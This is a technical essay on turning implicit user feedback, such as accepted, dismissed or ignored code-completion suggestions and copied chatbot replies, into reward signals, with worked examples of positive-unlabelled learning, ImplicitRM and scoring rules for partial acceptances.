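Acceptance also depends on who is using the tool. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions from 113 developers at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with a history of accepting more. They were associated with longer gaps between suggestions, projects with less code before the cursor and older versions of the editor. The length of the suggestion and its similarity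 to the preceding code made no significant difference.

From these results, Jiang and colleagues built a classifier with 12 inputs, none of which describes the text of the suggestion itself. It predicted acceptance correctly 92.2% of the time on a dataset with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions. Quality may still matter, because length and similarity are crude measures of whether code is right, and a developer may have a high acceptance rate because the model suits her work. The paper also defines several inputs as averages over all of a developer's logs, and the accuracy would be too high if those averages include the suggestion being judged. De Moor and colleagues at JetBrains reached a similar view after looking through the suggestions that their classifiers had misjudged, where they found that the user's choice was often a matter of personal taste.

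### A ten-second rule

A live product needs a rule that its plugin can apply immediately. RLinf's plugin uses a workable default, counting a suggestion as rejected if the user makes any other edit or doesn't accept it before a ten-second timeout. This labels every suggestion within ten seconds, so training never has to wait for a response that may not come. RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, which gives instructions for running the system, uses the same two labels, treating accepted suggestions as positive feedback and rejected ones as negative.

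RLinf's published results don't test the rule on users. The team didn't have enough users, so it used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, to score each completion from 0 to 10. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above the 6.5 of a model in the same family with about 20 times as many parameters. Because DeepSeek-V3.1 scored every completion, the experiment contained no ignored suggestions.

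The default can also produce blind rejections. The sample settings wait 350 milliseconds after the user stops typing, which is shorter than any of the delays that the nine developers tried. If the user resumes typing just as the suggestion appears, the plugin records a rejection before she has had time to read it. A team that adopts the rule can store the reason for each rejection and how long the suggestion was on screen alongside the label, so that it can change the scores later without collecting the data again.

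### How the meaning of no response varies between people

Even when people have seen and judged an output, a missing response can mean opposite things from different people. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* by asking volunteers to train a virtual dog. Rats approached from 12 points around the screen, and the dog had to learn which of four directions to run in. After each run, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing.

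The researchers classified 227 training sessions by whether the trainer responded more than half the time to correct runs and to wrong ones:

| Usual response to a correct run | Usual response to a wrong run | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | None | 125 |
| Reward | Punishment | 93 |
| None | Punishment | 6 |
| None | None | 3 |

A missing response suggests that the dog was wrong if the trainer mainly rewards, and right if she mainly punishes. How trainers mix rewards and punishments also depends on the people and the setting. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training communities, where rewarding without punishing is common. In three later experiments, paid online workers used both rewards and punishments in 86% of sessions and mainly rewards in only 11%.

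In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people train an agent to play a version of Pac-Man. They found that the value of the feedback depended on the instructions the teachers received and on how the algorithm interpreted silence. Telling users of a completion product that "pressing Escape improves your suggestions" might therefore change what an ignored suggestion means.

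Loftin and colleagues turn this into a probability model with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She gives no response to an action that she considers right with probability μ₊, and to one that she considers wrong with probability μ₋. The chance of each response is then:

| Response | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₊) | ε(1 − μ₊) |
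| Punishment | ε(1 − μ₋) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ₋) |
| None | (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ | εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ |

The same model can describe a completion tool, with acceptance as the reward and dismissal as the punishment. Suppose half of all suggestions are good, users never misjudge them, and they accept 60% of the good ones. They therefore ignore 40% of the good ones. If they dismiss only 10% of the bad ones, they ignore the other 90%, and the probability that an ignored suggestion was good is

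0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9) = 31%

If they dismiss 80% of the bad ones, it is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%

In the second product, an ignored suggestion is more likely to be good than bad, so penalizing it would usually be a mistake. Errors weaken both conclusions. At the 8.5% error rate that Loftin and colleagues estimated for their volunteers, the two probabilities become 34% and 64%.

Users who seldom press Escape resemble the trainers who mainly reward, as in the case of 20 acceptances, 5 dismissals and 75 ignored suggestions. If users accept 60% of the good suggestions and never accept or dismiss by mistake, about 33 of the 100 were good, and users ignored about 13 of those. About 18% of the 75 ignored suggestions were therefore good. Weighting the two rewards accordingly gives an ignored suggestion a reward of 0.18 × 0.75 − 0.82 × 0.25 = −0.07. This is one way to arrive at a small penalty, but the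 60% isn't in the log, and estimating it requires a statistical correction for unlabelled positives.

### Learning the meaning of no response

Loftin and colleagues built two learning algorithms on their model. The first, strategy-aware Bayesian learning (SABL), treats the trainer's habits as known. For each situation, it stores the probability that each action is right and chooses the most probable one. After the trainer responds or stays silent, it multiplies each probability by the matching entry in the table above, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

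Suppose each of the dog's four directions starts with a 25% probability of being correct, the trainer mainly rewards (μ₊ = 0.1, μ₋ = 0.9), and ε is 0.2. The dog runs left and gets no response. The probability of no response is 0.26 if left is correct and 0.74 if it is wrong, so the probability that left is correct falls to about 10%, and the probability for each other direction rises to about 30%. With a trainer who mainly punishes (μ₊ = 0.9, μ₋ = 0.1), no response would instead raise the probability for left to about 49%. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, no response leaves all four probabilities at 25%.

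The second algorithm, inferring SABL (I-SABL), doesn't know the trainer's habits in advance. It begins by treating every combination of μ₊ and μ₋ as equally likely. Explicit feedback reveals the right action in some situations, and the algorithm uses the pattern of responses there to infer the trainer's habits. In each situation it then chooses the action with the highest value of

α(n₊ − n₋) + β·n₀

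where n₊, n₋ and n₀ count the rewards, punishments and missing responses that followed that action. The weight α is positive as long as the trainer is right more often than wrong. The weight β is in effect a learned score for a missing response, negative for a trainer who mainly rewards and positive for one who mainly punishes. With the numbers in the dog example, a missing response from a trainer who mainly rewards would count for about three quarters as much as a punishment.

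In the first user study, Loftin and colleagues compared SABL with two learners that average numerical rewards. One removed the runs without a response, and the other scored them as zero. The dog learned the whole task in 17% of sessions with the first learner, 19% with the second and 53% with SABL. This version of SABL assumed that μ₊ and μ₋ were equal, so it also learned nothing from missing responses. Its advantage came from treating a reward or punishment as evidence about which action was right, instead of as a number to average.

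The second study gives better evidence on how to interpret missing responses, because it compared SABL, which ignores missing feedback, with I-SABL, which learns from it. The dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. The two learners took a similar number of runs to get half or three quarters of the task right, probably because I-SABL first needs some explicit feedback to work out the trainer's habits. Only 26 people completed a session, and they came from dog-training communities, where I-SABL could help most. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues also tested the algorithms on simulated trainers in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. I-SABL's advantage grew as the trainer's probabilities of giving no feedback after a correct action (μ₊) and after an incorrect one (μ₋) moved apart, and it performed about as well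 as SABL when they were equal.

A completion model cannot use I-SABL directly, because it has no short list of possible actions and rarely receives exactly the same code twice. A product team could adapt the idea by finding cases where later events show whether an ignored suggestion was good, such as when the programmer types the same text by hand. With enough of these cases, the team could estimate how often each group of users ignores good suggestions and bad ones.

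### Feedback that changes as the model improves

SABL and I-SABL assume that a person's response to an action doesn't depend on how the learner usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with online workers, who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The workers rated each step from −50 to 50. Each dog behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds, and then every dog took the same acceptable but indirect route in the third and last round.

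The average rating for the first step of the final round was 9.8 if the dog had previously behaved badly, −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well. The workers rewarded the step when it was an improvement and punished it when it wasn't. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles the advantage function from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

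Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and V(s) is the average value of what the learner currently does there. As the learner adopts a good action, V rises towards Q and the advantage shrinks to zero. This could explain why trainers in earlier studies gave less feedback over time, although they may also have become tired.

Programmers could respond differently to the same suggestion as a code completion model improves. A programmer who is used to an unreliable model might be pleased with one correct line. After a few months with a model that completes whole functions, she might ignore that line. Old logs would then overstate how often the line would be accepted today, and a fall in acceptance could reflect higher expectations. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* raises a similar possibility, that developers who get used to better-timed suggestions will become harder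 to please.

The comparison has limits, because the online workers were there to give feedback, while a programmer presses Tab to insert text she wants. That text is just as useful when she expected it, so acceptances should decline less than praise does. Dismissals are more like the workers' ratings in that they are often unnecessary. Typing also clears the suggestion, so a user may stop pressing Escape once bad suggestions no longer surprise her.

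### What the penalty is for

Why a user ignored a suggestion matters less if the penalty exists to limit interruptions. Mozannar and colleagues cite research showing that interruptions make people perform worse on the task they are doing. Even a correct suggestion can have this effect. If `sum(prices)` appears while a programmer is working out how to handle an empty list, she may spend three seconds reading it and lose her train of thought, with no benefit unless she uses it. On this argument, the decision to show a suggestion should depend only on whether the user will accept it now, and the full penalty gives the right incentive.

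The argument depends on ignored suggestions interrupting people as much as dismissed ones do. A suggestion that nobody notices barely interrupts the user. In the example with 20 accepted, 5 rejected and 75 ignored suggestions, showing the suggestion stops being worthwhile once the average penalty for ignored suggestions passes 0.18, or 73% of the full 0.25. If the penalty should be 0.25 when the user reads an ignored suggestion and zero when she doesn't, the model should show nothing if users read more than 73% of the suggestions they ignore. If they read fewer, applying the full penalty to every ignored suggestion makes the model show too few, and it then collects fewer responses that could correct the mistake.

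The penalty discourages both the interruption and the particular text suggested. If the programmer ignored `sum(prices)` because it came at a bad moment, the model may learn to write something worse in its place when it should have learned to wait.

A product with a separate filter can avoid much of this conflict. The filter predicts whether people will use a suggestion, so its developers can reasonably count ignored suggestions as negative examples, as de Moor and colleagues do. The developers of the model that writes the text can penalize the same events less. In Cursor's method, one model decides both what to suggest and whether to show it, so a single reward has to serve both purposes. In that case, it is better to split ignored suggestions by circumstance, if the log contains enough detail.

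A reasonable rule would apply the full penalty when the suggestion was on screen long enough to read and the user typed something different. It would apply a much smaller penalty when the user resumed typing within 0.3 seconds, or when a newer suggestion replaced the first before the user typed anything that differed from it. The smaller penalty should be above zero because the suggestion may still have distracted the user, and because without a penalty the model has no reason to avoid this outcome. In the example, a full penalty for 40 of the ignored suggestions and a penalty of 0.05 for the other 35 gives an average reward of 0.1375 − 0.10 − 0.0175 = 0.02. The model would still show these suggestions, but it would learn to stop if users typed something different just eleven more times per hundred suggestions.

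## Can a reward be learned when only the positives are labelled?

The small penalty of 0.07 for an ignored suggestion rested on a guess that users accept 60% of the suggestions they like. Positive-unlabelled learning is meant to replace such guesses with estimates. It trains a classifier on known positives and an unlabelled mixture of positives and negatives. In a product log, the outputs that users accepted or copied are the positives, and all the others are unlabelled. The classifier predicts how likely a user is to like an output, so developers can use it as a reward model.

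In symbols, the preference × action model of Wang and colleagues is

y = y* × t

Here y* is 1 if the user likes the output, and t is 1 if she is ready to act on it (having seen it counts as part of t). When many users meet the same kind of output *x*, the probabilities multiply as well:

s(x) = q(x) · e(x)

where s is the chance of a logged event, q is the chance that a user likes the output, and e is the response propensity. The log reveals s, but a reward for quality should follow q. As before, the formula treats every acceptance as a sign of liking.

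### Dividing by a constant

The simplest assumption is that users act on the same share of the outputs they like, whatever the output. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call this share *c* and show that

q(x) = s(x) / c

Suppose a product shows 1,000 outputs, of which 400 are good, and users accept half of the good ones. The log contains 200 acceptances, a raw rate of 20%. Dividing that rate by 0.5 gives the true share of good outputs, 40%.

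Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so a developer who only wants to know which of two outputs is better can use the raw acceptance rate. The correction matters when a score is compared with a fixed value, such as the reward of 0 for showing nothing. If the product should make a suggestion whenever the user has at least a 25% chance of liking it, and c is 0.5, the threshold on the acceptance rate is 12.5%. Applying the 25% threshold to the raw rate would withhold suggestions that the designer wanted to show.

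Elkan and Noto also calculate how likely an unlabelled output is to be good:

w(x) = [(1 − c) / c] · [s(x) / (1 − s(x))]

In the example, this is 1 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%, which matches the 200 good outputs among the 800 that users didn't accept. Training can then count each unlabelled output as a quarter of a positive example and three quarters of a negative one. With rewards of 0.75 for a good output and −0.25 for a bad one, an unlabelled output would score 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.

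All of this depends on knowing c, the probability that a good output is accepted. Elkan and Noto estimate it by training a classifier to predict acceptance and averaging its predictions over held-out accepted outputs. On artificial data with a true value of 0.2, they got 0.193 from 20 held-out positives. The estimate is right if the recorded features determine whether an output is good, because every good output then has exactly probability c of being accepted.

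People's tastes differ, so a suggestion's features are unlikely to determine whether a user likes it. Suppose users accept half of the outputs they like, and the features can only divide the 1,000 outputs into 500 of which users like 70% and 500 of which they like 10%. The acceptance rates are then 35% and 5%, and 175 of the 200 acceptances come from the first group. The average prediction over accepted outputs is (175 × 0.35 + 25 × 0.05) / 200 = 0.31, well below the true acceptance rate of 0.5 for liked outputs. Dividing the overall acceptance rate of 20% by this average gives an estimate that users like 64% of outputs, when they like 40%.

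Other estimators also need assumptions. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* that labels can be missing because few examples are positive or because positives are rarely labelled. Users would accept 200 of 1,000 outputs if 400 were good and they accepted half of those, if 250 were good and they accepted 80%, or if all 1,000 were good and they accepted 20%.

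### Measuring errors without known negatives

A second approach corrects the quantity that training minimises. A classifier's risk is its average loss, and with the simplest loss, which counts mistakes, it is the error rate. If π is the share of outputs that are good, the risk is

R = π·R_P⁺ + (1 − π)·R_N⁻

R_P⁺ is the loss on good outputs, where the right answer is "good", and R_N⁻ is the loss on bad outputs, where the right answer is "bad". The log has no sample of bad outputs from which to measure R_N⁻. It does have a sample of all outputs, which mixes good and bad in the proportions π and 1 − π. If R_U⁻ is the loss from treating every output as bad, and R_P⁻ is the loss from treating the good ones as bad, then R_U⁻ = π·R_P⁻ + (1 − π)·R_N⁻. Rearranging this and substituting it into the risk gives

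R = π·R_P⁺ + R_U⁻ − π·R_P⁻

Every term now comes from accepted outputs or from the whole log. Suppose a classifier calls 300 of the 1,000 outputs good, including 140 of the 200 accepted ones. Its estimated risk is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14, which corresponds to missing 120 good outputs and calling 20 bad ones good. Treating every unaccepted output as bad would give an error rate of 22%, because it would count 140 of the classifier's correct judgements as mistakes.

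A team applying this formula to a log has to calculate R_U⁻ over all 1,000 outputs, including the accepted ones with their labels removed. If it uses only the 800 unaccepted outputs, R_U⁻ falls to 0.2 and the estimated loss on bad outputs becomes 0.2 − 0.28 = −0.08, which is impossible.

Even with the right sample, the estimated risk can go negative during training. A flexible model can memorise the accepted outputs, classifying those 200 as good and the other 800 as bad. Its estimated risk is then 0 + 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, although it misses 200 good outputs, giving a true error rate of 20%. If the loss has no upper limit, the subtracted term can keep growing, so training keeps encouraging memorisation.

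Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, correct this by refusing to let the estimated loss on bad outputs fall below zero:

R̃ = π·R_P⁺ + max{0, R_U⁻ − π·R_P⁻}

In practice, the algorithm checks each small batch of training data. If the second term falls too far below zero, it takes a step that raises the term, which undoes some of the memorisation. In one test, a network had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The uncorrected version began with a lower loss on new digits than an ordinary classifier trained on 100 positives and 50 negatives, but ended with a higher one. The corrected version ended with the lowest loss of the three.

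The correction makes the estimated risk slightly too high on average, though this bias shrinks quickly as the data grow. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds on the same estimator but changes the loss to suit data in which one class greatly outnumbers the other. Both versions of the formula require π. For a log, π is the acceptance rate divided by c, so both still depend on the unknown response propensity.

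Robotics researchers have used this method to learn rewards. In *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020) started with 8,000 recorded episodes of a simulated robot arm for each of four tasks. About a quarter of the episodes were successful. They randomly chose about one in 16 of the successes as demonstrations and left all the other episodes unlabelled. They then trained a reward model on this mixture, scored every episode with it, and used the scores as rewards to train a policy.

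| Source of the reward | Score on sliding task | Score on stacking task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for demonstrations, 0 for everything else | 58 | 208 |
| Reward model without positive-unlabelled learning | 173 | 232 |
| Reward model with positive-unlabelled learning | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The first row is the robot equivalent of scoring ignored suggestions as zero without further correction. Żołna and colleagues trained the reward model on only half of the unlabelled episodes, because a model that scores its own training data may have memorized which examples had labels. The same precaution makes sense for a product log. Unlike a product's users, however, they chose demonstrations at random, so every successful episode had the same chance of a label.

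### When some good outputs rarely draw a response

The constant fails for copying in chat, where good factual answers draw far more copies than good conversational replies. Suppose a chatbot gives 500 answers of each kind:

| | Factual answers | Conversational replies |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 250 (50%) | 350 (70%) |
| Response propensity | 60% | 10% |
| Copied | 150 (30%) | 35 (7%) |
| Estimate after dividing by the overall c of 0.31 | 97% | 23% |

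The chatbot is better at conversation, but both the raw and the corrected figures rank its factual answers higher.

If propensity depends only on the user's prompt, training can avoid much of this harm by comparing responses to the same prompt, which all have the same propensity. But propensity also depends on the form of the response. Someone who asks how to handle a dispute with her landlord might copy a drafted letter but only read advice to phone him first, so a model trained on copies would learn to write the letter even though the advice was better.

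When the propensities are known, Bekker and colleagues correct for them by weighting. A copied factual answer stands for 1/0.6 = 1.67 good answers, and a copied conversational reply stands for 1/0.1 = 10 good replies. The weighted totals are 250 and 350, which are the correct counts. In training, each copied reply counts as a positive example with weight 10 and a negative example with weight −9. The negative weight cancels the nine uncopied good replies that training would otherwise count as bad.

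These weights are sensitive to mistakes. If the team wrongly estimates the propensity for conversation at 20%, it will calculate 175 good replies when there were 350. An accidental copy also counts as ten good replies.

The approach requires the propensity to depend only on variables recorded in the log. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) calls this the most general assumption the field can work with, because modelling becomes impossible if labelling depends on missing variables. For copying, a missing variable might be whether the user has a document open to paste into.

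### How ImplicitRM works

Products seldom know their users' response propensities. ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, tries to learn preference and propensity together. It assigns each output to one of four latent groups, meaning groups that the log doesn't record:

| Group | Liked | Ready to act | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|
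| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copied |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Nothing |

Training repeats these steps:

1. A frozen language model converts the prompt and the response into a list of numbers.
2. Two small neural networks read those numbers. One estimates the chance that the user likes the response, q, and the other estimates the chance that she is ready to act, e.
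3. A copied response belongs to the positive and active group. For an uncopied response, the method divides the probability among the other three groups in proportion to q(1 − e), (1 − q)e and (1 − q)(1 − e).
4. The first network moves towards the total probability of the two positive groups, and the second towards the total probability of the two active groups.

Suppose the current estimates for an uncopied response are q = 0.6 for being positive and e = 0.3 for being active. The chance of a copy was 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the chance of no copy was 0.82. Given that it wasn't copied, the response is positive and passive with probability 0.42 / 0.82 = 51%, negative and active with probability 15%, and negative and passive with probability 34%. The preference network therefore trains towards 0.51 for this response, whereas it would train towards 0 if uncopied responses counted as rejections.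 Bekker and colleagues used the same formula for unlabelled examples in 2018.

### What the experiments tested

Wang and colleagues had no log of real copying, so they simulated one from three datasets in which each response already had a rating, for helpfulness (HelpSteer), overall quality (UltraFeedback) or severity of harm (PKU-SafeRLHF). They divided the responses into good and bad at the median rating and simulated users who acted on only some of the good ones. They then trained reward models on this log and compared the predictions with the true labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain.

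| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as negative | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Non-negative estimator | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| Best other baseline | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets. The older non-negative estimator, which assumes a constant propensity, achieved 83% of ImplicitRM's improvement on HelpSteer, 86% on UltraFeedback and 40% on PKU-SafeRLHF. On the first two datasets, most of the benefit came from no longer treating missing feedback as a definite negative.

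R² also makes the simplest method look worse than it is. Suppose half the responses are good and users act on half of those. A model that separates good from bad perfectly, but treats silence as negative, predicts 0.5 for every good response and 0 for every bad one. Its R² is only 0.5, and doubling its scores would raise that to 1 without changing the ranking. The penalty for scores that are too low grows as fewer users respond. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the simplest method was about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of good responses and 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

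ImplicitRM was designed for cases where users are more likely to act on some kinds of response than others, such as factual answers and conversational replies, but its simulation leaves out this difference. The simulation first has users act on every good response and half of the bad ones, then randomly hides or restores good responses until the log contains the chosen share. Actions on bad responses aren't recorded, so in the final log every good response was equally likely to be acted on.

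Wang and colleagues also tested two reduced versions of the method. One was meant to ignore the possibility that unlabelled responses are good, and the other kept the propensity network frozen. Their R² was 0.244 and 0.219 on HelpSteer, 0.446 and 0.395 on UltraFeedback, and 0.685 and 0.646 on PKU-SafeRLHF, but the paper's text and table label the two versions in opposite ways. The results are also hard to interpret. If no unlabelled response can be good, the preference network trains on the same targets as the method that treats unlabelled responses as negative, yet both versions score well above that method. The version with the frozen propensity network may do badly because the network is stuck at the wrong value, which wouldn't show that propensity varies.

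The last experiment used the reward models to train chat models. It used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. A constant factor in the reward largely cancels in that comparison, so this is a better test of whether the reward model puts responses in the right order. Another language model then judged how often the trained models, here the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, responded safely to harmful requests:

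| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as negative | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Best other method tested | 90.6% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |

The ranking was the same with a smaller Qwen3 model. The judge counted a refusal as safe, so a model that refused more requests, harmful or not, would also score well. The simulated users gave positive feedback only to the safer responses. A real person who asks a chatbot for malware and receives it may well copy it, and a reward learned from copying would favour the harmful answer.

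### Two explanations that fit equally well

Wang and colleagues describe ImplicitRM's objective as theoretically unbiased. They prove that if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones, the training loss equals, on average, the loss under the true preferences. The theorem is correct, but getting the group probabilities right is the hardest part, because they are computed from estimates of q and e, and the logged data constrain only the product of q and e.

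Take the response with a 0.18 chance of being copied. Users might like it 60% of the time and act on 30% of those occasions, or like it 30% of the time and act on 60%:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Preference, q | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Propensity, e | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Chance of a copy | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Chance that an uncopied response was liked | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Preference after the next update | 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.51 = 0.6 | 0.18 + 0.82 × 0.15 = 0.3 |

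Both explanations give the observed data the same likelihood, and the training procedure leaves either one unchanged. The same is true of any values of q and e whose product is 0.18, including q = 0.18 and e = 1, which assumes that silence always means dislike. More data would make the estimate of 0.18 more precise but would not help to choose between these pairs.

Restricting the form of the preference and propensity functions can reduce the number of pairs that fit the data. In *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) prove that if each function is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the features, and the two sets of weights differ, only the true pair and the same pair swapped will fit. They choose between the two by assuming that the preference function has the larger weights in total. ImplicitRM's networks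 are more flexible, so the proof doesn't cover them.

ImplicitRM has no such rule for telling preference from propensity. Its networks have the same design, read the same input and follow symmetric updates. If both outputs start at 0.5 for the response in the table, the updates keep them equal, and they settle at √0.18 ≈ 0.42, which is wrong for both preference and propensity.

This wrong answer could still improve R². With perfect ranking and a constant propensity of 0.5, the predicted score for good responses would rise from 0.5 to √0.5 = 0.71, and R² would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. Real networks start from different random weights, so they may not follow this path exactly. But some of ImplicitRM's measured advantage might come from raising scores that were too low, which doesn't require separating preference from propensity.

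### Collecting data that separates them

Separating the two factors requires information beyond their product. One source is a variable that changes how readily people act but not how much they like the output. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, study the equivalent problem in search engines, where users click a result only if it is relevant and they notice it, and noticing depends on its position on the page. They prove that relevance can be recovered, up to a common scale, if and only if results that have appeared in more than one position link all the positions together.

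A chatbot could apply this by randomly varying the size of its copy button. Suppose users copy one kind of answer 30% of the time with a large button and 15% with a small one, so the large button doubles the propensity. If they copy a second kind 20% of the time with the small button, they would copy it 40% of the time with the large one, so they like it a third more often than the first. This comparison doesn't measure how often they like either kind.

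The comparison works only if propensity depends on the button and not on the kind of answer. If users rarely copy conversational answers whatever the button looks like, the experiment can't put conversational and factual answers on the same scale. Bekker and colleagues similarly require propensity to depend on fewer attributes than preference does. For example, a team could use the user's device and the type of task as inputs to the propensity network, and add the response as an input to the preference network. If the propensity model has too many attributes, it can account for differences that actually come from preference. Chen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every item has its own circumstances, so every click can be attributed to those circumstances in a model that rates all items as equally relevant.

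Asking users directly can supply the missing scale. The product would choose outputs at random, including ones users had ignored, and ask whether they were useful. Suppose 200 people answer about conversational replies. If 140 say the reply was good and 14 of those 140 had copied it, the estimated propensity to copy a good reply is 10%. With so small a sample, the true figure could plausibly lie between 5% and 15%, so each copied reply might represent 7 to 20 good ones. People who answer may also be more likely to copy replies than people who dismiss the questions. Even so, a few thousand random questions would test the correction, which millions more unlabelled events could not do.

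### Using dismissals as known negatives

Explicit dismissals also add information, provided the team knows how readily users make them. Suppose users are equally ready to accept what they like and to dismiss what they dislike. The chance of acceptance is then q·e, the chance of dismissal is (1 − q)·e, and dividing removes the propensity:

q = acceptances / (acceptances + dismissals)

With 20 acceptances, 5 dismissals and 75 ignored suggestions, q = 20/25 = 80% and e = 25/100 = 25%. In a code editor, 80% is probably far too high, because users seldom need to press Escape to dismiss a suggestion.

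Dismissals are also an unrepresentative sample of bad outputs. Programmers might press Escape mostly on long suggestions that cover the code they are reading. A classifier trained on those dismissals as if they were typical of bad outputs would learn that long suggestions are bad and learn little about short, wrong ones.

Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama (2018), in *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data*, handle this by dividing the risk into three parts:

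R = π·R_P⁺ + ρ·R_D⁻ + (1 − π − ρ)·R_O⁻

The first part covers good outputs, the second covers bad outputs like those in the negative sample, and the third covers all other bad outputs. If 400 of 1,000 outputs are good and users dismiss 50 bad ones, the three parts have weights of π = 0.4, ρ = 0.05 and 0.55. The log has no labelled examples for the third part. The method first trains a classifier to estimate σ(x), the chance that an output belongs to either of the first two parts. It then treats unlabelled outputs as negatives with weight 1 − σ(x), so an ignored suggestion with σ = 0.3 counts as 0.7 of a negative. Where σ is high, the method relies on the labelled examples instead.

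In their experiments, adding biased negatives this way gave better classifiers than using positives and unlabelled data alone. The method still assumes that the positives are representative and that the developer knows π and ρ. If users almost never copy good conversational replies, those replies will resemble neither the copied nor the dismissed outputs, so their σ will be low and the method will treat them as bad.

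### Trusting silence less

Recommender systems offer a simpler option that doesn't estimate propensity at all. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, built a system to recommend television programmes from what people had watched. They gave each viewer and programme a preference of 1 if the viewer had watched any of it and 0 otherwise, and attached a separate confidence to that value:

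confidence = 1 + α·r

where r is how many times the viewer had watched the programme, with 0.7 for 70% of one showing. They found that α = 40 worked well. A programme watched once therefore has a confidence of 41, and one never watched has a confidence of 1. The system tries to match both values, but an error on the first costs 41 times as much.

Hu and colleagues kept the unwatched programmes because removing them would leave only positives and discard most of the evidence about dislike. They used viewing time to measure confidence rather than liking, since someone may watch a series she quite likes every week and her favourite film only once.

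For a reward model, an acceptance could have a weight *w* and an ignored suggestion a weight of 1. If users accept an output with probability s, minimising the weighted squared error gives it a score of

w·s / (w·s + 1 − s)

With w = 41, an output users accept 20% of the time scores 0.91, and one they accept 2% of the time scores 0.46. These scores are useful for ranking, but they aren't probabilities that users like the output. The score passes 0.5 when the acceptance rate s exceeds 1/(1 + w), so choosing a weight amounts to choosing a display threshold. A weight of 41 sets the threshold at 2.4%, which is low enough for a list of television programmes but probably too low for suggestions that interrupt someone's typing.

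A single weight for silence can't correct for differences in propensity. The factual answers that users copied 30% of the time would score 0.95 and the conversational replies they copied 7% of the time would score 0.76, still in the wrong order. But the weights can vary with the evidence, just as the penalty for an ignored suggestion can depend on its time on screen and what the user typed next. The developer would still choose those weights by judgement, but the model would learn less from the silences that are least likely to reflect an opinion.

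## How much credit should a partly accepted suggestion earn?

A user can accept the first line of a suggestion and leave the rest. VS Code lets her accept a word or a line at a time. According to Microsoft's interface file, the editor reports which of these she did and the length of the text "accepted already". That wording suggests a running total. In that case, if she accepts `sum` and then the rest of `sum(prices)`, the two reports would give lengths of 3 and 11, and a developer who added them would credit 14 characters for an 11-character suggestion.

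A product team also has to decide how much to reward a partial acceptance. GitHub's *Glossary* for Copilot's usage figures includes partial and full acceptances in one total and lists lines of code accepted as a separate measure. A model rewarded on the first measure would learn to write suggestions of a very different length from one rewarded on the second.

### Four rules and one example

A developer could score acceptances in at least four ways:

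- **Any acceptance:** one point if the user takes any part of the suggestion.
- **Whole only:** one point if she takes all of it, and nothing otherwise.
- **By length:** one point for each line or character she takes.
- **By length, minus reading:** the same credit, less a charge for every line the product shows her.

Suppose each line of a suggestion has a 0.8 probability of being right if all the lines before it are right. The probability that the first *n* lines are all right is then 0.8ⁿ. The user keeps the lines before the first wrong one. If the product only lets her take everything or nothing, she accepts only when every line is right. The table gives the average reward per suggestion.

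| Lines shown | Any acceptance | Whole only | By length, whole acceptances | By length, correct opening lines | Correct opening lines, minus 0.3 per line shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1.54 | 1.95 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 1.64 | 2.36 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 2.69 | 1.19 |
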